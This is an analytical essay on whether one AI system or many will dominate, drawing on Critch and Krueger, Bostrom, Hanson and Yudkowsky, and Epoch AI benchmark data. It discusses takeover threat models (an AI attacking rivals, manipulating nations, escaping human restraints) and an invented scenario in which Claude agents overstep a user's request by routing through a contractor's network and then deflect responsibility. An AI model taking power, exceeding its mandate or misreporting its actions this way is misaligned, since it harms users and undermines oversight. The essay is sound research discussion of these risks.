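# One dominant AI system or many: plurality, coordination and accountability among independently built AI tools

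## What it means for there to be one AI system or many

People who study the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many advanced AI systems there will be. Some expect a unipolar outcome, in which one system outgrows the others and controls them. Others expect a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful systems exist and none can override the rest. The answer affects what safety researchers should work on, since getting one system to behave well is a different problem from getting many to behave well together.

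An AI tool is any AI system that someone puts to use on tasks. A narrow tool does one kind of task, such as trading shares, and a general tool does many kinds. Some of those who expect many tools to persist draw a practical conclusion: the tools will have to coordinate, and people will have to understand how they do it. The argument has five premises:

1. Many separately built AI tools will exist.
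2. Several of them, narrow ones included, will be able to do great harm.
3. Harm can come from the interplay of tools even when each does what its owner wants.
4. The tools must therefore coordinate with one another.
5. Their coordination must stay understandable to the people who answer for them.

Much of this argument draws on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which surveys technical research that might help prevent human extinction. Critch and Krueger expect strong incentives to copy and share any powerful AI system, and they call this the multiplicity thesis.

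In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch compares harm that occurs without a disobedient tool to pollution. A driver gets to work on time and her exhaust does her almost no harm, but the total harm to everybody outweighs her gain. Critch and Krueger give the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example involving machines, and attribute it to competing parties' use of trading algorithms.

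Harmful interplay among AI tools does not by itself show that they need coordination, because the interplay would also stop if only one tool were left. Critch and Krueger allow for this, saying that if the relations among very powerful systems prove too complex to arrange safely, researchers could advise the world to build at most one, or none. So the need for coordination follows only if many tools will exist anyway.

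In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, tell an invented story set in 2030 and ask how many AI actors it contains. A user taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a network analysis service that runs on GPT-7, while a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The surviving systems all report that they followed the user's instructions. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the routing.

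### What there can be one or many of

The number of AI systems depends on what is counted, and the most basic unit is the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic, regulatory and technical definitions and finds that most of them distinguish poorly between a "model" and a "system". It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of computations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A chatbot app is a system in this sense, and the model is the part of it that training produced.

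A model can run many times at once. Each running copy starts out identical to the others but has its own task and builds up its own memory. Many copies now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using software and other tools, with little human input. A base model is a trained general-purpose model that companies use to build many products and agents. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. The people in control may be the developer, a customer, a government or a single user.

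By these measures, the story has one user, at least three models (each from a different developer), eighteen running copies of Claude, and an unknown number of Qwen agents.

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. In a podcast, Critch accepts that all the world's self-driving cars could count as one system with many builders. He and Krueger speak of several systems when the units are "operationally separated", meaning that they run on physically or virtually separate hardware, with fast connections inside each unit and comparatively slow ones between units. Engineers can use this test, which doesn't depend on who owns the units or what they are for, but separation is a matter of degree and Critch and Krueger set no threshold. Neither definition settles whether a group of machines acts as one.

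Arbel and colleagues look at goals instead, and explain why using twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat the pair as one and punish both. On this view, a hundred copies with a shared goal are one actor for the law's purposes, while two copies of the same model with opposed goals are two.

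*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation on rivalry among AI systems, sets a similar condition. It requires several systems with different goals, each holding only part of the power over the world and none able to destroy or control the others. A useful definition of "multipolar" has to be close to this, because a thousand obedient copies of a dominant system would still be unipolar.

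### Monolith, singleton and monopoly

"One AI" can mean three different kinds of dominance, which people often confuse when arguing about the future. A monolith is one AI system that by itself does most of what advanced AI does in the world. A market monopoly is one seller controlling the supply of a product. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory (Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?*, 2005).

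A single AI system, a single seller and a single highest authority can each exist without the other two. Suppose a consortium of governments ran one AI system that did nearly all advanced AI work, gave the output away, and could switch the system off by a vote of the members. That would be a monolith, but nothing would be for sale and the member states would remain sovereign. Now suppose one company sold every AI tool on the market, with a separately trained model for each trade, and a court could still break the company up. That would be a monopoly, but it would run many systems and answer to a higher authority.

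Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends. His example is a democratic world republic, in which thousands of firms could sell competing AI tools. A singleton doesn't even need a headquarters. If a moral code required its followers to favour one another, and they could monitor and enforce compliance well enough, holdouts might find it in their interest to join. Bostrom would count the result as a singleton if the code was prescriptive enough to produce coordinated action across all of society.

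The concentration of the AI market is weak evidence about whether a singleton is coming. A monopolist can remain subject to the state, and the agency at the top might be a government or treaty system that permits many AI companies. Bostrom's concept is broad enough that a singleton is considerably easier to predict than a single all-controlling machine, and readers who confuse the two will overrate the support for predicting such a machine.

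### Three hard cases

When a company runs a thousand copies of a model, there is one model, one developer and one party in control. If each copy runs by itself and sends the others only short messages, there are a thousand systems by the wiring test. By the test of goals there may be one or more, since the copies have separate tasks and memories and could come to work against each other. Critch and Krueger advise against treating such a fleet as a single agent, because doing so hides the work of balancing each unit's autonomy against the group and dividing up responsibilities. Poor coordination could waste energy or pollute even when every machine serves the same owner. The fleet is therefore one system for the question of who holds power, but it is better treated as many for predicting what it will do.

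AI systems are harder to count when ten companies sell products built on one base model, each adding its own instructions, filters and interface. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, there are ten systems and one model. If one company retrains the parameters, it arguably has a second model, though one that inherits much from the first.

Courts and regulators already have to decide which layer is at fault. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the behaviour. The Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and the service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may still have been embedded in the model, where a remedy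 aimed at the service could not remove it. A defect in an added component affects one company's product, but a defect in the base model can appear in all ten, so counting brands overstates how independent the products are.

The last case is a network of agents that behaves like a corporation. Arbel and colleagues want the law to create "A-corps", legal entities that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI manager holding that certificate could grant narrow permissions to subordinate AIs, which might be copies of models from several developers. Such a network might have general ability that no member has alone, a possibility known as patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence).

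Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity when asking whether a network of AIs is one actor. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, and an A-corp with registered owners would provide it directly. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They expect A-corps to provide this too, because AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals are. They therefore expect managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers choose badly to run out of resources and disappear.

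The argument for thick identity is theoretical and probably overstated. Human firms also face bankruptcy, yet they still employ people who pursue private ends. Arbel and colleagues discuss murderous Wal-Mart employees to make a related point. They also grant that lower-level AIs may not share the managers' goals, and rely on those AIs having less power. Such a network could therefore count as one actor when it signs a contract but as several when something goes wrong inside it.

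### Who delegates to whom

Critch and Krueger avoid some of these puzzles by describing the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They classify cases by the number of people and the number of AI systems, naming the people first.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a person whose assistant sorts her email | Single/multi: a company running a thousand copies of a model |
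| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: several states setting policy for one powerful system | Multi/multi: Uber's and Waymo's cars on the same roads |

A "single human stakeholder" can be an institution, if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They say it is an open research question when an institution meets that condition. An institution that meets it may also later stop doing so. For example, the creators of a powerful system may be united until the system works, and then come into conflict over what to do with it.

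Work can also be delegated through a chain of companies. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch imagines Microsoft using an OpenAI model to summarise thousands of customer emails so that its programmers can decide what to fix next. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the repairs, but nobody is responsible for the whole process. Critch thinks the worst risks will go unattended when responsibility is spread out in this way. Companies have much stronger commercial reasons to make a product do what its buyer wants than to prevent a failure that is no single company's fault.

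Successful delegation depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is people's ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is their ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is their ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. If Alice delegates a job to Bob, comprehension means Alice gets information from Bob, instruction means she gives him information, and control means she takes the job back.

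Understanding and control are harder to define for groups. Critch asks whether a team understands a system when each member does, or only when the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. Critch and Krueger note that an owner can switch off most present-day machines, but that the internet has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means. A multi/multi world could likewise let people switch off each AI system but not all of them together.

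### Great harm without general intelligence

In its most extreme form, the claim that even narrow tools could be very dangerous rests on what Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans then living could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. Critch contrasts this with a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door, which might transform energy and geopolitics, but which people could stop by not answering the door.

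Critch and Krueger list three capabilities that might make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. The second is replication too fast for civilisation to intervene, as a virus can kill a large organism without being cleverer than it. The third is social acumen, enough skill at manipulation to get nations to cede control of their resources. They argue that a system could have one of these without being "superintelligent" in Bostrom's sense of being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

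This shows a possibility in principle, and Critch and Krueger attach no probability to it. The three routes also do not support the claim about narrow tools equally well. A machine that outperforms all of science is hardly narrow, so the claim depends on replication and manipulation, and Critch finds runaway replication less plausible than technological autonomy. But a tool need not be prepotent to do great harm. One that helped cause a disaster and could then be switched off would still satisfy the second premise.

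Many AI tools that are each easy to stop could be prepotent together, since Critch and Krueger use "system" to include a collection of units. They give the example of cooperating systems that surprise everyone by being able to bargain collectively with states.

### What is likely and what would be better

Predicting whether one AI system or many will prevail is different from judging which would be better, and an argument for a prediction does not by itself support a judgement, or the reverse. Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could prevent arms races that a divided world cannot, but if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. Separately, he thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Wu also treats the two questions separately, arguing first that competition among many AIs is a real possibility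 and then that it would be safer for humans.

Critch says of preventing extreme concentrations of power through AI, "I both predict and encourage" it. He has a reason to do both, since a forecast about human choices can come true partly because people act on it. But combining them also makes his forecast harder to assess, because a listener cannot easily tell how much of it is evidence and how much is encouragement.

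In their joint paper, he and Krueger are more careful. They decline to predict whether future institutions will manage to coordinate their use of powerful AI, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. A reader can accept that without believing that many systems are the likelier or safer outcome. They need only think that a world of many systems is fairly probable and that the solutions would take a long time to find.

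## The case that one system will dominate

The best-known argument that one AI system will come to control the others has four steps:

1. AI that improves AI can turn a small lead into a large one.
2. A large enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate every rival.
3. Almost any goal gives the leader a reason to stop rivals from arising.
4. The considerations that keep a human organisation from seizing control restrain an AI less.

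Most of this argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The case for the first step owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. All three wrote before companies built products on large general-purpose models, so their arguments are about AI in general, not any present-day system.

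### How a small lead could grow

Yudkowsky expects progress to accelerate sharply once an AI can do AI research, because each improvement will then also improve the researcher, whereas human brains have stayed the same through decades of work on computers. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new fissions each fission sets off. For a self-improving AI, k is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before progress stops, but if k stays above 1, the total grows without limit.

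The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky notes that neutron output can double in a tenth of a second when k is only 1.0006. Doubling at that value takes more than a thousand rounds, but each is extremely short. Computers also work much faster than people. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him as expecting the rise to take weeks or hours. In the scenario that worries him most, the AI starts out less intelligent than its programmers but works much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, and by then understands intelligence well enough to improve faster still.

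Rapid growth turns a short lead in time into a large lead in ability. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace writes that the leaders in his historical examples of technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If two AI projects are six months apart and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable.

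A project that starts its rapid growth slightly late could therefore still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom expects growth to be especially fast just after a "crossover point", when the system begins to contribute most of its own improvement. This burst alone could open a decisive gap, even if the rest of the rise were slower.

### Whether improvements stay where they are made

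Hanson objects that progress rarely stays inside one team. He imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, and keeps the results secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

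According to Hanson, a winner's lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins help a competitor win again. It is smaller when firms need one another's products, share technical standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it once did.

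This is a forecast of rapid change. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether such growth would happen inside one system or across a whole economy.

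Yudkowsky replies that an AI's output feeds back into the AI much more directly than Engelbart's tools fed back into his team, and that the resulting improvements would be hard to pass on. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own internal concept of it. Even if they run the same source code, they would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. The exchange would be much harder between AIs of different designs, and a change to one AI's code is hard to apply to another's. General algorithms would be easier to share. But an AI that could understand and install a new algorithm could already do AI research, and Yudkowsky expects the runaway growth to start before there are many such AIs.

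This reply applies better to trade between AIs than to leaks between people, because a rival team that obtained the leader's entire program would not need to translate anything. Bostrom's answer, as Grace and her readers discuss it, is that even a rival who watched the leader closely would need months to change its approach. One reader asked why the rival couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another suggested that the rival might be slow to accept that its own method had lost, or might have the wrong hardware. These delays would protect the leader only if it grew very fast.

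Yudkowsky was also describing the field in 2008, when research groups built AIs with incompatible designs. He allowed that AIs with the same design and programmers might share what they learned. Products built on one base model come close to that exception, since an improvement to the base model can reach all of them, although the model's developer decides when.

To his credit, he made a prediction that events could contradict. If he was right, programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and then slightly beyond, without the AI gaining insight into its own workings and taking off.

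Wu, whose dissertation argues that lasting competition among AIs is possible, objects that a fast takeoff is not certain, and that if growth is slower, a rival could catch up through a lucky breakthrough. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a fast takeoff is unlikely. Wu's argument from diminishing returns is stronger. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, k falls, and rivals have time to catch up with a leader that has stopped improving.

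Wu also expects energy use to hold the leader back, and estimates that the Go-playing program AlphaGo drew more than 164,000 watts in 2016, compared with about 20 watts for a human player. Rivals also have to pay for electricity, so this constraint helps them only to the extent that it slows everyone down.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's main historical comparison, which he calls only "vaguely analogous", is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. Wu concludes instead that the American lead over the Soviet Union was too small to bring dominance. The outcome can't settle the matter, because the United States could have left the world as it was either because it was unable to take over or because it chose not to.

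Readers of Grace's guide proposed a case in which the attackers did win. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire, and the same happened with the Incas. Other readers replied that disease had helped the Spaniards and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. Allies make a takeover by a small force more plausible, but the Spaniards' reliance on them also means that better technology was not enough on its own.

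The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissenting note to the guide. He argues that new technologies usually spread because they are more useful when more people use them, so a small group normally does better by selling or leasing its technology. A small group also does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its small size. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

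A commenter called this too demanding, since a project might need to control only the world's main armies, or might steal what it could not earn. Christiano thinks others are more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm is to get away with stealing theirs. He agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would probably give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he thinks such a change is unlikely. Much of the dispute over decisive leads is therefore about how fast capability will change.

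A lead can be decisive only if whoever has it can act as a unit. Grace also argues that all the running copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies. She says this is how new technologies usually turn out.

Wu is most persuasive about the time between a discovery and its use. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such an interval, rivals can work from the same scientific knowledge. They also need only enough power to resist the leader, which Wu thinks usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate.

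The point about delay still holds, though an AI that could also speed up engineering would shorten the delay. The claim that resistance is quicker is an assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who model this contest, treat the times needed for attack and defence as quantities to estimate. Wu adds that a leader may not know about secret projects. Bostrom accepts that such projects are hard to detect, but a hidden rival matters only if it is strong enough to resist once the leader finds it.

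### Why a leader would stop its rivals

An AI could have reason to attack its rivals even if it were not hostile and did not value power for its own sake. If its only goal were to prove theorems, a rival of similar strength could still take over the computers it runs on or switch it off, and then fewer theorems would be proved. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein infer from it that the first sufficiently powerful AI would plan an attack on all potential rivals and carry it out as soon as it could.

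Bostrom argues more mildly in his earlier paper on singletons that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to prevent others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. That might not involve destroying anyone. Sebastian Hagen, commenting on Grace's guide, suggests that the leader could leave other AIs alone as long as they stayed below a certain level of power.

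Whether the first powerful AI would attack depends on what kind of AI it is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" to mean a general intelligence that is strategic and power-seeking. Their model cannot be evidence that the leading AI would seek power, because it assumes this. Wu objects that an AI with several goals would weigh many considerations, and that the action it rated highest might not help it control the world.

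This objection is partly right. Such an AI could still benefit from stopping rivals, but the benefit would have to outweigh the effort and risk of trying. If an AI's goal were to run one factory safely for a year, attacking the world's other AIs would probably put the factory in more danger. But one factor Yudkowsky adds to Hanson's list is ambition, because competitors that don't want a superior position probably won't reach one. The leading AI might therefore be more ambitious than the average AI.

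### Restraints on people that might not apply to an AI

A leader that could take over might not do so. The United States did not conquer the world in the 1940s, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike. Bostrom examines what stops human organisations from taking over and whether each restraint would also work on a superintelligent AI.

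People usually value additional resources less as they acquire more of them. Few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold. An AI might not value additional resources less as it gained more, so a gamble for control of the world could look worthwhile to it. People also hold back from such gambles because they observe absolute prohibitions or settle for results that are good enough. They hesitate, too, because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, but a superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.

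Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and disenfranchise the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the other fifteen. All hundred members therefore have good reason to defend the existing rules. Bostrom says this problem would not apply to an AI that was a single unified agent.

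Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have been enormously destructive, even for a country with a monopoly on the bomb. Bostrom thinks a country would be much more tempted if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

These arguments show that an AI could lack human restraints, not that it would, and Bostrom mostly makes only the weaker claim. Its makers could try to give it limited goals or absolute prohibitions. A dominant AI that ran as thousands of copies also wouldn't necessarily be a single agent.

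Wu concedes too much in reasoning that software has no emotions to distract it and that the parts of an AI system always share its interests, so "betrayal will never happen". Being software doesn't guarantee this. The point about cost also isn't specific to AI, since better technology would make conquest cheaper for a government too.

### Three routes to one system

An AI could take control for itself, a developer or state could use AI to take control, or rival projects could agree to merge. These three outcomes depend on different steps of the argument, though people often discuss them as a single prediction.

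| Step | An AI takes control | A developer or state takes control with AI | Projects agree to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small lead grows into a large one | Needed, unless one breakthrough is enough | Helpful, but the lead could come from money or theft | Not needed |
| A large lead is decisive | Needed | Needed | Not needed, though fear of such a lead is a reason to join |
| Almost any goal favours stopping rivals | Needed | Not needed, but people must want control | Not needed |
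| Human restraints affect an AI less | Needed | Not needed, but people must overcome their own restraints and keep control of the AI | Not needed, but the parties must trust or monitor one another |

Of the routes to one dominant AI system, state control has the clearest precedent. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and answered to the US military, and through it to the government and an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a takeoff, and thinks a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. If a state took over a project, its builders would no longer control it.

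Governments might also fail to notice in time. Bostrom recalls that Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to get Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb.

The essay *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and presents the race as one between free countries and authoritarian powers, above all China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* identifies several hidden premises in arguments of this kind, starting with the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. That claim needs separate treatment, because a state could gain a great deal from AI and still be unable to override its rivals. Even a state that succeeded might create a singleton, meaning a single top-level decision-maker, that relies on many AI systems rather than one.

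A merger of AI projects would require trust between them, even if none had a decisive lead. Countries have built large projects together, such as the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider. Bostrom notes that they did so mainly to share costs, and that collaboration would be harder on a project with enormous security implications.

The United States offered in the Baruch plan of 1946 to give up its nuclear monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies. In 1986 Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him. The United States would not share even its milking technology with the Soviet Union at the time.

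Fear might build support for a singleton where these offers failed. In his earlier paper, Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war, and he suggests that another catastrophe could speed up that support. Wu's objections concern the size of the gap between rivals, so they don't apply to this route.

Bostrom's forecast of a singleton has no deadline, so it could still prove right after many separate powers had coexisted for centuries. He thinks a singleton, once formed, might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Wu claims only that competition among AIs could be stable "for a significant amount of time", and explicitly not forever. Both views would fit a long period of many AI systems that ended in a world under a single authority.

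## The case that powerful systems will multiply

In their multiplicity thesis, Critch and Krueger argue that soon after someone learns to hand tasks effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to gain a share of control over it, and its creators or other institutions will probably have incentives to reproduce what it can do. The argument for a single dominant system focuses instead on what the leader could do to its rivals.

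### Four ways one system becomes many

Critch and Krueger describe four pathways:

1. Outsiders want to own the system or share control of it, because it could have such large effects.
2. The creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question, especially if they doubted that they would succeed or did not know how the system would turn out.
3. The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
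4. Other research groups see what the system can do, and have intellectual and financial reasons to build their own version.

When outsiders gain a share of control or the creators fall out, more people direct the system, but there is still only one. Selling copies adds systems, but they all come from the same developer. Only replication produces separately built systems, so the case for a multipolar outcome depends mostly on it. A falling-out can also lead to replication, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The two companies now compete to have the most capable model.

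Sales also spread less power than the thesis suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to a model, which they can withdraw, and they decide which requests it will refuse. Customers who need more control therefore have a reason to look elsewhere. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of research by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that when the AI company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to defend itself.

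The multiplicity thesis predicts that people will have incentives to build multiple powerful systems, which is weaker than predicting that those systems will exist. It could be true even if there were only one powerful system, if cost, law or the leader itself stopped people from acting on those incentives.

### Why people would resist a single system

Critch argues in the Future of Life Institute podcast that people's fear of concentrated power is another reason to expect many systems. People tend to oppose anyone much more powerful than themselves, and many are also uneasy about holding such power. He imagines a company, Alpha Corp, that announces a plan to build a superintelligent machine and use it to make the world good. A few employees might like the idea. But building the machine is hard, so a large organisation will probably win the race, and some of its members will probably object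 to taking over the world. People outside the organisation will object too.

Critch therefore expects AI companies to take on specific jobs for customers, as companies do now. Whoever delegates a job also hands over some power and responsibility, and as this happens many times, both spread across the economy.

He also thinks this will happen quickly. Developers cannot sell a powerful system until users can get it to do what they want. Once researchers solve that problem for one user and one system, the technology will leave the laboratory, and others will copy and modify it. So progress on getting a single system to do what its user wants shortens the time left to prepare for many systems.

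Some people conclude from the multiplicity thesis that the first system should be powerful enough to prevent all the others. Critch accepts that this inference is logically valid but calls it politically and socially "crazy", because a plan to take over the world would alienate everyone whose cooperation the planners needed.

Critch makes one exception for militarisation, which could centralise power over AI on a massive scale because someone with "a lot of guns" could demand all the responsibility. He wants states to avoid militarising AI, partly so they don't frighten other states into doing the same, and admits that avoiding this outcome is "a big if".

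This is a large exception, given that Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project they believe is close to a takeoff. Critch's argument also applies only to takeovers that need willing people. It gives no reason to think an AI could not take control for itself, and it weakens as AI does more of a company's work, because a company with few human employees has few potential dissenters.

### An ecology of AI systems

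In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, contrasts three perspectives on advanced AI. In the "superintelligence perspective", the main concern is an AI agent with vastly greater abilities than humans. In the "AI ecology" perspective, a diverse, global population of AI systems develops, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Alone or together with people, these systems could exceed human abilities at strategically important tasks without any one of them being far ahead of the rest. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which can change economies and armies even if no individual system is very powerful.

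Dafoe's example of an ecology comes from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace humans economically without a superintelligence taking over at any particular moment. Such a world can be dangerous even if nobody in particular is at fault. Dafoe compares these risks to the urban sprawl and climate change that followed the combustion engine.

He does not claim that an ecology is the most likely outcome. He considers the three perspectives compatible and recommends a broad range of research because he is very uncertain which will matter most.

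In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe explains why a useful technology tends to spread even to people who don't want it. Technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

This supports the prediction that rivals will try to replicate a powerful system. But competition can also reduce the number of rivals, since those that fall behind lose the resources they would need to catch up. Researchers can measure whether AI developers are keeping up with one another.

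### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. When a model sets a record, Epoch counts the days until the release of the next model to beat it.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead through June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

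The lead passes between developers much less often than these figures suggest. A later Epoch AI table also lists 17 record-holders after GPT-4, but in eight cases OpenAI was replacing its own model. The lead changed developer nine times, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ever held it. OpenAI had three separate runs in the lead, each lasting 180 to 216 days. It had the top-scoring model about 80% of the time between the end of GPT-4's lead and the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

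Some of the changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in the later table, where each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0 in the analysis of how long leads last, but Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7 in the later table.

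The evidence that rivals can catch up is stronger than the evidence that the leader keeps changing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored about six points higher on the index than Anthropic's best public model. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead equaled about five months of progress. Anthropic closed the gap in less than seven weeks. But the index measures test performance, mostly of public models, so it can't show which developer has the best unreleased model or the most money, customers or computing power.

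The leading developers are also all in the United States. According to another Epoch AI analysis, every record-setting model since 2023 came from there, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. The developer cannot take it back afterwards. If open-weight models stay nearly as capable as the best closed ones, advanced capabilities will spread far beyond the few leading companies.

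Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took each day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the number of days since that date. To test for significance, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations.

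By this generous standard the average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model must actually have the higher score.

Under the stricter version, for example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a little over four months behind the top score. It was released on 16 July 2026 and scores 157.3 in Epoch's later table. The top score had passed that level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

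Two other recent analyses estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of cybersecurity skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
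| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model that is not significantly worse, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
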